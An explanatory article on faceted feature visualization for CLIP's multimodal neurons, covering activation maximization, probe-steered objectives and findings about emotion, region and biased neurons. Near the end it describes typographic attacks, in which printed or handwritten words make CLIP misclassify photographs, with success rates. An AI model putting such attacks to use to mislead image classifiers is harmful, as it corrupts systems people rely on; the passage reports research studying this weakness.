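# Faceted feature visualization: picturing the different things a multimodal neuron responds to

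## Neurons that respond to several kinds of image, and early attempts to picture them

Faceted feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. It produces synthetic pictures of what a single neuron responds to, and lets the researcher choose which part of the response to draw, such as faces, buildings or written words. Gabriel Goh and colleagues introduced it in 2021, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, to examine CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. The technique addresses a problem that predates CLIP: many neurons respond to several quite different kinds of image, and one picture cannot show them all.

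### Drawing what a neuron responds to

An image network is a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the output of the layer below. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, where "neuron" usually means a whole channel, which is one pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

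The obvious way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the images that activate the neuron most. These dataset examples are real pictures, but they can contain other features that happen to appear alongside the one the neuron responds to. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the neuron might respond to the dogs or to the grass.

Feature visualization builds an image instead. The core idea goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and also goes by the name activation maximization. The researcher freezes the network and adjusts the pixels. Starting from random noise, a program calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*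 (2025) gives the update as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where *x* is the image, *f(x)* the neuron's activation and *η* the step size. This is gradient ascent. It can reach a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, but there may be better images elsewhere.

In this bare form, the procedure fills the image with noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the neuron nonetheless responds strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs that exploit quirks of a network to produce wrong answers. They say they do not fully understand the cause, though part of it seems to come from layers that skip or pool positions, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give a simpler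 reason, that the set of all possible images is so vast that many unrecognizable ones satisfy the objective. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still reports high-frequency artifacts from naive optimization and still uses the 2017 remedy.

That remedy is a prior, a term or constraint that pushes the image toward a certain kind of picture. In its general form the search becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big( f(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

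where *R(x)* is large for images that look unnatural and *λ* sets how much that counts. One common choice of *R* is total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses noise, but it also discourages legitimate edges. Other priors work without a penalty term. If the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, patterns that depend on exact pixel positions tend to die out. Olah and colleagues combined such transformations, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees, with a change of coordinates: their program adjusts the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies, after separating out correlated colours, so that fine detail no longer dominates each step. MaCo, a later method that *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes, holds the strength of each frequency at the dataset's average and optimizes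 only the phase, roughly where each wave sits in the image.

A prior can also be a generative network trained on real photographs. The researcher then searches only among the images this network can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues point out that it may be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the prior. If a neuron responds only to fur, a generator that has learned to draw whole dogs may well add eyes and a nose, and a viewer could not tell from the picture that the generator had added them. Weak priors carry less of this risk, but their images are less natural and less like those the model under study processes in use.

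### Facets, and neurons with unrelated ones

Even a well-chosen prior doesn't settle what a visualization should show when a neuron responds to several kinds of image. The standard example comes from Nguyen and colleagues. Their network, a variant of the image classifier AlexNet, was trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes, with one output neuron per class. The "grocery store" neuron must activate for both a storefront and rows of produce, whose pixels have almost nothing in common. Each of these kinds of image is a facet of the neuron.

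Gradient ascent can draw any facet that raises the neuron's activation, such as apples or a shop window. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized that different areas of the image therefore drift toward fragments of different facets, which would explain the mixed colours, scales and object parts in earlier visualizations. Gradient ascent can also fail in the opposite way, by showing only one facet. Nguyen and colleagues report that Erhan's group usually got the same picture from different random starting images, which would lead someone who saw only that picture to conclude that the neuron detects one thing.

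In a small experiment in the 2016 paper, the researchers took two photographs from different groups within a class, for example one of ostrich heads against a blue sky and one of distant ostriches on a grassy plain, and blended them in varying proportions. Optimization from these blends often produced one scene or the other and seldom a hybrid. The starting image therefore matters a great deal, but even a blended one can lead to a clear picture of a single facet.

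Unlike the grocery-store neuron, whose facets are related, a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A common explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so some neurons must represent more than one feature.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of language models, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call a neuron faceted if it responds to related things, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. They call this distinction "currently a subjective definition", because one can cluster the inputs that strongly activate a neuron and count the groups without learning whether the groups share a meaning. The distinction matters less for drawing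 pictures, since a single optimized image can misrepresent either kind of neuron.

### Sorting the images first

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, had already tried to visualize the different styles that a network recognizes within one class, such as oranges or pool tables. Nguyen and colleagues credit this as the first method to visualize several facets, but it showed only two per output neuron. Their own algorithm aims at a fuller set by finding the facets in real images and then giving the optimizer a separate starting point for each. For a class neuron it begins with the roughly 1,300 training images of that class:

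1. Feed each image through the network and record its code, the 4,096 activations of the last layer before the output.
2. Compress each code to 50 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the codes vary most.
3. Lay the codes out on a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together.
4. Divide the plane into clusters with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, here ten.
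5. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest its centre, pixel by pixel, into one blurry mean image.
6. Run activation maximization from that mean image instead of from noise.

The researchers chose the number 15 by trial and error; averages of 1, 50, 100 or 200 images worked less well. For a neuron in a hidden layer, which has no class of its own, they used the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most.

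For the grocery-store neuron, the algorithm produced separate pictures of differently coloured rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop from the car park. Some of the produce pictures were so specific that the network classified them first as "custard apple" or "fig" and only second as "grocery store". Many training photographs labelled "grocery store" also show nothing but fruit or vegetables. The ten pictures for the bell-pepper neuron included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. In the paper's own visual comparison, starting from mean images also gave more natural colours and more coherent scenes than earlier methods.

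The method did not work for stuffed peppers. They formed their own cluster, but optimization that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper seemed to drift to a whole one. Perhaps stuffing has little effect on the neuron, in which case the failure is informative. Or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the gradient toward them is steeper. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. This is a general weakness of the approach, because the mean image sets where the search begins but nothing in the objective keeps it there.

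The weakness was clearer in hidden neurons near the top of the network. One responded to turtles and scuba divers, but also to sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The result looked like a turtle with goggles whichever mean image the researchers started from, even one of faces or cars. They could not establish whether the neuron responded to each of these subjects separately or to some shared outline, even after trying two other methods that highlight the responsible pixels. A preliminary attempt to penalize images for straying from the mean image's code did not help either. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures are not evidence that a neuron has ten facets.

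### Pushing the images apart

Olah and colleagues judged that the 2016 approach had limited success, and proposed a simpler method that doesn't require sorting a dataset. It optimizes several images at once for the same neuron, with a diversity term that favors differences between them.

The measure of difference comes from style transfer, the technique for repainting a photograph in the manner of an artwork. For each image, the program takes the activations of a layer and computes a Gram matrix *G*, whose entry for channels *i* and *j* is

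$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}[x,y,j]$$

Here *x* and *y* are positions in the image. An entry is large when the two channels are strongly active in the same places, wherever those places are, so the matrix records textures and combinations of features and discards the layout. The program then flattens each image's matrix into a single vector and scales it to length 1; call the result *u*. The diversity term compares these vectors for every pair of images *a* and *b*:

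$$C = - \sum_{a \neq b} u_a \cdot u_b$$

The product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Because of the minus sign, raising *C* makes the images less alike. The program maximizes *C* together with the neuron's activation.

For one GoogLeNet neuron, ordinary optimization produced a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, which made fur texture a better guess. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The extra pictures corrected a wrong reading, which supports the method more strongly than variety alone would.

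The paper describes drawbacks of the term that pushes the images to differ. It can make unrelated artifacts appear, such as eyes, which is a problem when the researcher is trying to find out whether the neuron responds to eyes. It can also make the images differ in unnatural ways. For a neuron that responds to balls, a researcher might want a football in one picture and a golf ball in another, but the term does not separate them cleanly. It also does not let the researcher choose a particular facet. The 2021 method does, by steering the image toward a theme that the researcher defines with example pictures.

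### CLIP, linear probes and the "Halle Berry" neuron

CLIP made the problem of facets more pressing. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector. For each training batch of *N* images and their *N* texts, the model learns to make the vectors of the true pairs similar and those of the *N*² − *N* false pairs dissimilar. The batch size was 32,768, so each batch had over a billion false pairs. Classifiers such as AlexNet learn a fixed list of labels, whereas CLIP learns from whatever people write beside pictures, including names, places and moods. The version most relevant here, RN50x4, has an image encoder that uses about four times the computation of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional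 network.

The 2021 method also relies on linear probes, which Alain and Bengio compare to thermometers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer without changing the network. To answer a yes-or-no question, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. If it answers well, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. When Alain and Bengio placed probes along a ResNet-50, the error in predicting an image's class fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they probed. However, a probe may score well even if the network doesn't use the information, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that probes offer limited insight into causation.

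The 2021 article takes its title from a comparison with neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from electrodes implanted in eight epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. It did not respond to other images of Catwoman. Such cases were rare. Of 993 recorded units, some of them groups of cells, 132 responded to at least one picture, and eight of those also responded to the written name of the person or object pictured. The researchers cautioned against inferring one neuron per concept, because some units responded to more than one person or object and the patients could view only a tiny portion of all possible images.

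In CLIP, a multimodal neuron responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of written words. The words must appear in an image because the term covers only what the image encoder receives. OpenAI's 2021 announcement describes CLIP's neurons as extreme examples of the multi-faceted neurons in earlier networks. It compares the Halle Berry neuron with a CLIP neuron that responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

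## How the 2021 method steers an image toward a chosen theme

Ordinary feature visualization doesn't let the researcher choose whether a picture of CLIP's Spider-Man neuron shows a spider, a masked face or a written word. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that does, by adding to the objective a term that favors one theme, such as faces. The article credits Goh with developing the method and Olah with the earlier diversity work it builds on.

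The article's appendix uses "facet" broadly. A detector for dog heads in any pose has separate facets for heads turned left, turned right and facing the camera. A boundary detector responds to a change of texture between two sides, whichever texture is on which side. Goh and colleagues believe that whether optimization mixes facets or draws only one has to do with mutual inhibition, in which the features behind one facet suppress those behind another. If drawing a left-facing head weakens the response to right-facing ones, including both in a picture does little to raise the detector's overall response.

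### From example images to an objective

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect images of the theme, and a second set of generic natural images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in a layer below the neuron.
3. Train a linear probe on those activations to tell the theme images from the generic ones.
4. Optimize an image to raise the neuron's activation together with a term that uses the probe's weights.

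The probe's weights describe how the theme differs from ordinary photographs, rather than everything the theme looks like. Eyes are common in portraits and rare elsewhere, so a channel that detects eyes should get a large positive weight, while a channel for foliage may get a negative one. Blurred backgrounds occur in both sets, so a channel that detects them should get a weight near zero. If nearly all the face images are close-ups, though, the probe can also learn to rely on close-up framing.

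The full objective is

$$f(g(x)) + w^T\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Its parts are:

- *x* is the image, and *g(x)* is the list of its activations in the lower layer.
- *f* is the remaining computation from that layer up to the neuron, so *f(g(x))* is the neuron's activation.
- ∇*f(g(x))* is a list of slopes, one for each lower-layer activation. Each slope gives how fast the neuron's activation rises as that lower-layer activation rises.
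- ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
- *w* is the list of probe weights. The operation *w*ᵀ multiplies each entry of the list that follows by its weight and adds up the results.

The product *g* ⊙ ∇*f* estimates how much each lower-layer channel contributes to the neuron's activation. If a channel has an activation of 4, and a small increase in it raises the neuron's activation by half as much, its estimated contribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If *f* is linear, setting the channel to zero would lower the neuron's activation by exactly 2; otherwise, the figure is an approximation. This is a form of attribution, a family of techniques that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes as explaining the relationships between neurons.

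A face probe normally multiplies each activation by a weight, and the total measures how face-like the image is. The faceted objective applies the same weights to each activation's contribution to the neuron instead, so the total is high when the activations that drive the neuron are also the ones that distinguish faces.

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, relate this to TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an earlier method that uses the same kind of probe. TCAV treats the probe's weights as a direction, roughly "more striped", and calculates whether a small move in that direction would raise a classifier's score for a class such as "zebra". TCAV multiplies the weights by slopes, while the facet term also multiplies by the activations, so a channel with zero activation in the current image adds nothing to the total, however steep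 its slope.

Brown and Kvinge's version of the formula uses the same symbol for the probe's layer and the neuron's layer. If they were the same layer, the formula couldn't steer the image, because a neuron's activation doesn't depend on the activations of other neurons in its layer. Every slope except the neuron's own would be zero, so the probe's other weights would have no effect. The probe therefore has to use a lower layer, as Goh and colleagues specify.

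### The example images

For the architecture, indoor and nature themes, Goh and colleagues took images from SUN397, a scene recognition dataset. For pose, they used bounding boxes from VOC2012, which are rectangles that annotators drew around objects. The face theme mixes FairFace, whose creators balanced it for race, gender and age, with Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of portraits used in research on image generators. The appendix doesn't explain the mixture, but FairFace's balance is useful because a probe that learned "face" from a narrow group of people would push every neuron's picture toward that group. A viewer might then wrongly conclude that the neuron itself responds most to that group.

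The appendix gives text and logos as examples of themes but names no image set for either. Both were in use, since OpenAI's 2021 announcement labels pictures as "any", "text", "face", "logo", "architecture", "indoor" and "nature". Text is the most important theme for the article's argument about multimodal neurons. The choice of text images would affect the result, because photographs of street signs, scanned pages and words on a plain background would each give the probe somewhat different weights.

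### Why the probe scores contributions

A simpler objective would add the probe's ordinary score to the neuron's activation:

$$f(g(x)) + w^T g(x)$$

Goh and colleagues considered this version and rejected it because, in practice, the one with ∇*f* "produces far higher quality feature visualizations". They believe ∇*f* acts as a filter, reducing the influence of lower-layer features irrelevant to the neuron.

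A small example shows how such a filter would work. The numbers are invented. Take a neuron that responds to a certain person's face and to that person's written name, and suppose that the lower layer has only three channels. Suppose also that *f* is locally linear, meaning that near the current image the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the channels, plus a constant. Call those weights *v*. They are also the slopes, so ∇*f* = *v*, and the faceted objective becomes, apart from the constant,

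$$\sum_k v_k g_k + \sum_k w_k v_k g_k = \sum_k v_k(1 + w_k)\, g_k$$

Each channel *k* therefore has a total weight of *v*(1 + *w*). In the simpler objective its weight is *v* + *w*. With a face theme, the two compare as follows:

| Channel | Effect on neuron, *v* | Probe weight for faces, *w* | Faceted: *v*(1 + *w*) | Simpler: *v* + *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Letter strokes | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
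| Skin texture | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Both objectives score eyes above letter strokes, as the researcher wants. They differ on skin texture, which is typical of faces but has no effect on this neuron. The faceted objective gives it no reward, but the simpler objective rewards it as much as it rewards eyes, so the optimizer would fill the picture with skin.

Another advantage of the product is that it keeps the balance between channels the same whatever the scale of a neuron's activations. That scale is arbitrary and may be much higher for one neuron than for another. If every *v* in the example doubles, the faceted weights double to (6, 1, 0). The simpler weights become (4, 1.5, 3), so the theme counts for less. A researcher who used the simpler objective would need to retune it for each neuron.

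The simpler objective may also have produced worse pictures because the probe's score outweighed the neuron's activation. If so, a well-chosen multiplier might have reduced the difference in quality, but the researchers don't say in the appendix whether they tried one. They based their case on how good the pictures looked to them and reported no measurement, and a picture can look better without showing more accurately what the neuron responds to.

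Goh and colleagues made the same substitution in the diversity term, comparing pictures by *g* ⊙ ∇*f* instead of by raw activations, and report that it improved the results "dramatically". The likely benefit is again relevance, because two pictures no longer count as different if they differ only in backgrounds that don't affect the neuron.

### Where the filter goes wrong

The filter works for channels that don't affect the neuron, but not for all channels that inhibit it. The example could include a fourth channel, for foliage. Foliage lowers the neuron's activation, so *v* = −1, and it is strong evidence against a face, so *w* = −2. Its weight in the faceted objective is −1 × (1 − 2) = +1. Drawing leaves therefore raises the objective, although leaves suppress the neuron and don't belong to the theme. The simpler objective correctly penalizes leaves, with a weight of −3.

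The error occurs for any inhibiting channel whose probe weight is below −1. Smaller probe weights would prevent it but also weaken the steering. If every *w* in the example were a tenth as large, foliage would correctly have a negative weight, −0.8, but eyes would have 1.2 and letter strokes 0.95, which would favor a face only slightly. A better remedy might be to set negative contributions to zero before applying the probe's weights, so that foliage keeps its ordinary weight of −1. The appendix doesn't discuss inhibiting channels, so it is unclear how often they spoiled a picture.

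Inhibition is also hard for related tools to handle. Hamblin (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, attributes this to the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once a ReLU's output is zero, further inhibition does not change it. Hamblin therefore studies images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, and splits each image into an exciting part and an inhibiting part. The faceted objective instead adds both kinds of contribution into one total.

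Another problem is that the slopes describe only the current image. In a simple case of mutual inhibition, a neuron might add the outputs of two detectors, one active only when face features outweigh text features and the other only when text outweighs faces. Each outputs zero when inactive. If the image contains mostly text, only the text detector is active, and adding eyes would weaken it, so the slope for eyes is −1. With a probe weight of 2, the faceted objective gives eyes a weight of −1 × (1 + 2) = −3, so the face theme pushes the image away from faces. The simpler objective would give eyes a weight of −1 + 2 = +1 and push the image toward faces.

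The example shows that the theme doesn't fully control which facet appears, although real neurons are seldom this simple and Goh and colleagues report no such failure. If early random patterns in the image happen to favor text, the facet term can reinforce them. A researcher who gets no face from one starting image should try several others before concluding that the neuron has no face facet.

### What the appendix leaves open

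The appendix omits several details needed to rebuild the method. For example, it places the probe in "the lower layers of the model" without specifying which ones. The choice probably matters a good deal. A probe for faces can use little more than colours and edges if it is close to the pixels, while the channels just below the neuron may already combine several facets.

The printed formula also has no multiplier on the facet term, so the size of the probe's weights sets the balance between neuron and theme. That size depends on how the researcher trains the probe. A common training option penalizes large weights, which shrinks them all and has the effects on steering and inhibition described above.

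The appendix also doesn't specify whether gradients pass through ∇*f*. When the program computes how each pixel affects the objective, it can either treat ∇*f* as fixed at each step or account for how changing the pixels changes ∇*f*. In the second case, it could raise the objective by making the neuron more sensitive to eyes, without drawing more of them. The choice should make little difference in a network built only from linear operations and ReLUs, because there ∇*f* stays constant until a unit switches on or off. It could matter more in a network that uses smoother functions.

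For the researchers' own settings, the place to look is OpenAI's *clip-featurevis* (2021), a small Python repository for reproducing some of the article's diagrams.

### Telling the neuron from the theme

The researcher has to choose the themes in advance, and a facet outside the list gets no picture of its own. The list would work fairly well for the grocery-store neuron of the 2016 work, since "architecture" should bring out the storefront and "indoor" the aisles. But no theme on the list separates left-facing dogs from right-facing ones, the appendix's first example of a neuron's facets. If a neuron responds to a country's food as well as its landscapes, the method might produce pictures of only the landscapes.

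Dataset examples can help a researcher choose themes. *Feature Visualization* points out that these examples include images that activate a neuron weakly as well as strongly. By looking through them, the researcher may notice a subject that deserves a theme, then use optimization to visualize that facet. This brings back some of the dataset sorting that the diversity term had made unnecessary.

A theme that does produce a picture is harder to judge. A face in a faceted visualization is partly there because the objective rewards faces. Strong priors generally have this problem, but here the prior favors what the researcher is looking for. The filter reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A neuron that doesn't respond specifically to faces may still respond to curves or warm colors, and the optimizer can increase whichever of these features the probe associates with faces until something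 face-like appears.

One control is to measure the neuron's activation on the finished picture, without the facet term. The researcher could compare this with its activation on an ordinary visualization of the same neuron, and on a generic face optimized for the probe's score but not for the neuron's activation. If the faceted picture activates the neuron no more than the generic face does, we learn little about the neuron from the picture's particular features.

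Another control is to apply the face theme to neurons that don't respond to faces in real photographs. If the resulting images showed clear faces, that would mean the method can draw a face for almost any neuron. If they were shapeless, a recognizable face in another neuron's image would be much better evidence that the neuron responds to faces. The appendix reports neither control.

Brown and Kvinge's experiments show why such controls would be useful. They applied the method to InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, with themes from a collection of texture photographs. For one channel, a "striped" theme gave a striped picture and a "dots" theme gave a dotted one, so the steering works outside CLIP. But we can't tell from the pictures alone whether the channel responds to both patterns or the themes supplied them.

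In the same study, Brown and Kvinge tested how much the result depends on the example images. They visualized every channel in four layers, with and without the facet term, and compared the sets of pictures using a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance, which uses another network's activations to measure how much two sets of images differ. The distance between two runs with different groups of striped and generic images was only 0.26, so using different unaltered examples had little effect. Small alterations designed to mislead the probe raised the distance to more than 1.3.

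Random noise in the striped images also shifted the results, even though it wasn't designed to mislead. Brown and Kvinge conclude that methods of this kind are brittle and may also work less well when the example images differ from the network's training images. To reproduce CLIP's text pictures, a researcher would therefore want the example images used for the text theme, or at least very similar ones.

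## What the images showed about CLIP's neurons

OpenAI published its pictures of CLIP's neurons in Microscope, an online catalog in which every neuron of several image networks has its own link. OpenAI built the catalog partly so that readers can look up a neuron and judge claims about it. Without it, visualizing a whole network can take hundreds of hours of processor time. For RN50x4, OpenAI released feature visualizations and dataset examples for every neuron, and its announcement displays selected neurons theme by theme. The pictures labeled "any" are presumably ordinary visualizations with no theme.

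In the 2021 article, Goh and colleagues took neurons from the final convolutional layer of four CLIP models and sorted them by hand into families, including regions, people, emotions, religions, art styles, holidays, brands and colors. They illustrated each neuron with a single picture, ordinary or faceted, whichever showed it best. They chose each neuron's label after looking at its visualizations and at hundreds of images that activate it. The gallery is a good guide to what they concluded, but it is weak evidence that the conclusions are right, because they already had a view of each neuron when they selected the pictures.

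The first discoveries came before Goh developed the faceted method. Michael Petrov and Goh found the Spider-Man neuron by looking through dataset examples. The team also printed thousands of English words as images, ran them through the image encoder and recorded which words activated each neuron most. A third tool, text feature visualization, repeatedly alters a string of text to find the caption that best matches a neuron. The faceted method's text theme instead produces a picture with letters in it.

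### Emotion neurons

CLIP has dozens of neurons that respond to emotions. They suit the faceted method well because each neuron's facets look very different from one another. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds to slang such as "OMG!" and to surprised faces, even when something hides most of the face. With the face theme, Goh and colleagues obtained pictures of expressions that matched the neurons' emotions, such as smiling, crying and wide-eyed shock.

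The objective rewards faces, so their presence in these pictures means little. The expressions are more informative. If the same face probe steered every picture, the probe alone can't explain why one neuron's face smiles and another's cries. The difference must come from the neurons, or perhaps from the random starting images. A blind test, in which someone who hadn't seen the labels tried to match the pictures to the emotions, would make the case stronger, but the article doesn't include one.

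A picture of a smiling face also doesn't show that a neuron responds to happiness in general, because a neuron that detected only smiles might produce much the same picture. CLIP does have such narrower neurons, including one for silly expressions that responds most to pouting "duck faces" and peace signs. The evidence that the happiness neuron is broader comes from its response to written words. Text feature visualization gave similar results, including a garbled caption for the "shocked" neuron that begins with "omg!" However, the researchers picked the published captions from a set of 28.

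Goh and colleagues also studied how CLIP uses these neurons when it matches images with phrases such as "I feel jealous". They listed the image neurons that contribute most to each match, then removed some by hand. The list for jealousy combined a "success" neuron with a "grumpy" one, and the list for boredom combined "relaxed" with "grumpy". To check the calculation, they ran a blank image through the network, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron on each list, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. This test gives direct evidence of what a neuron does in the model, which no visualization provides. Some of the combinations were troubling, such as the one for "pressured", which included a neuron for Asian culture.

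### How many neurons are interpretable

To estimate how common such neurons are, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 from the final convolutional layer. They judged 38 of them (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%) interpretable. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, and they couldn't interpret the remaining three (6%).

The interval accounts for chance in which 50 neurons were sampled, but not for the possibility that other people might have sorted them differently. The check also doesn't measure how much the faceted images helped, because the researchers could consult dataset examples and lists of words as well. To measure that, one could give faceted images to only half of a group of volunteers and compare how well each half predicted the neurons' responses to new images. The images would be most likely to help with the nine polysemantic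 neurons.

Neurons with several facets also occur in RN50x16, a larger version of CLIP. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) describes a butterfly neuron in this model whose sub-concepts include butterfly clothing.

### The Trump neuron

An optimized picture shows what activates a neuron most strongly. To study the rest of a neuron's range, Goh and colleagues used real images:

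1. Measure the neuron's activation on images from the same source as CLIP's training data. The researchers measured it before the ReLU, so that inhibition appears as a negative number instead of zero.
2. Divide the range, from the strongest inhibition to the strongest activation, into equal intervals.
3. Collect a fixed number of images for each interval. The most extreme intervals are so rare that filling them meant checking millions of images.
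4. Have a person sort the images into categories without seeing the activations.
5. Calculate what share of the images in each interval belongs to each category.

Nick Cammarata labeled more than 1,500 images across three neurons. About 650 of them were for a neuron that seemed to represent Donald Trump. Of the images that activated this neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% related to Trump, including effigies and caricatures as well as photographs. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence.

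The labeled images are much better evidence than a portrait that resembles Trump, because they were real and the labeler could have found that many of those that activated the neuron most strongly showed someone else. However, the labeler knew the hypothesis, and it influenced the choice of categories. The method also measures only how often a strong activation means Trump, not how often an image of Trump produces a strong activation. A second experiment helps with this limitation. The researchers searched the web for photographs of various public figures giving speeches and found that the neuron's typical activation was highest for Trump.

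The study also found that images related to Black and gay rights inhibited the neuron, which a picture made to maximize its activation would not show. The sample contained only four such images, so the researchers collected the top ten search results for each of "black rights" and "gay rights". These produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero.

### Region neurons

Region neurons respond to images associated with a place, such as country and city names, buildings, clothing, wildlife, prominent people and the faces of the most common ethnicity there. Many also respond to the matching part of an unlabeled world map. Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% with a looser definition, based on the words that activated each neuron most.

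One of the researchers' first visualizations of a South Africa neuron contained a word they didn't recognize, "Imbewu", which turned out to be the name of a South African television drama. They don't specify whether the picture was ordinary or faceted. The example is a stronger argument for visualization than a face that matches its label, because the researchers couldn't have read the word into the picture by expecting it, and a probe trained to detect text in general would have been unlikely to favor it.

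Such pictures can leave out some of what a neuron responds to. One example is the neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", for which Goh and colleagues labeled more than 400 images. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, such as the logos of phone companies. Medium activations, which are far more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent. The researchers suggest that a person's appearance is weak evidence of a region but is present in every photograph of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare.

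Most of the images that activate this neuron, then, show something different from the images that activate it most strongly. Maximizing its activation would tend to produce flags and names. The face theme might produce a face, but the picture wouldn't show that faces account for most of the medium activations. This was the first neuron the team had studied closely where they saw such a change, so it isn't clear how common the pattern is.

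The labels themselves can also be wrong. The article calls this one the "East Africa" neuron, although Ghana is in West Africa.

### Conjoined neurons and biased associations

Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to several subjects whose names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons conjoined. The subjects overlap only superficially, in one facet, which here is spelling.

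The researchers offer several possible explanations for a conjoined neuron. It may be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as when the letters are very large. It may also be efficient for the network to store such subjects together. The researchers haven't ruled out coincidence either, since every subject has many facets and some unrelated subjects will resemble each other in one. Faceted images would be a natural way to examine a conjoined neuron, since a text picture could show the shared letters and an architecture or nature picture could show where the subjects differ.

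Not every strange combination has a link of this kind. *clip enrichment circuits* (Hough, Liu and Ryan, 2021) describes a neuron in RN50, a smaller CLIP model, that responds to both the word "you" and bloody wounds, and traces the two responses to separate inputs from earlier in the network.

Other combinations reflect prejudice in the training data. OpenAI reports a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues also describe a neuron that responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack", "Islam" and "Muslim".

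They checked whether this last association went beyond one neuron. For each word, they recorded the activations produced by an image of the written word, then subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Without the subtraction, "terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, but only because every image showed black letters on a white background. With the subtraction, "terrorist" and "Muslims" still had a similarity of 0.52, the highest the researchers saw between "terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror". So the association extends across the layer, though the evidence comes from written words rather than optimized pictures. These similarities don't measure how much the association biases CLIP's output in a given use.

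### When written words change the classification

If CLIP's neurons respond to written words as well as to objects, a misleading word might change how the model classifies a photograph. Goh and colleagues call adding such a word a typographic attack. One neuron responds to waste containers and to the words "trash" and "garbage", so they printed "trash" eight times on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. A linear probe on CLIP's activations then classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers, although the lettering changed less than 8% of the pixels on average.

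The response to text therefore matters beyond the visualizations. However, the experiment doesn't show that this neuron caused the errors, because adding a word changes many activations at once. The researchers also found successful attacks by trying short class names, such as "pizza" and "iPod", without studying neurons.

Handwritten words can also mislead CLIP models. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words on them, and had models choose between the object and the word. RN50x4 chose the object 98.19% of the time when the researchers had covered the writing, but only 32.90% of the time when it was visible, below the 50% expected from guessing.

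The weakness also affects versions of CLIP other than those in the 2021 article. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced it in such versions to a small group of components in the later layers. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, still treat it as an open problem for systems that use CLIP's image encoder.

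### Large models and the missing San Francisco neuron

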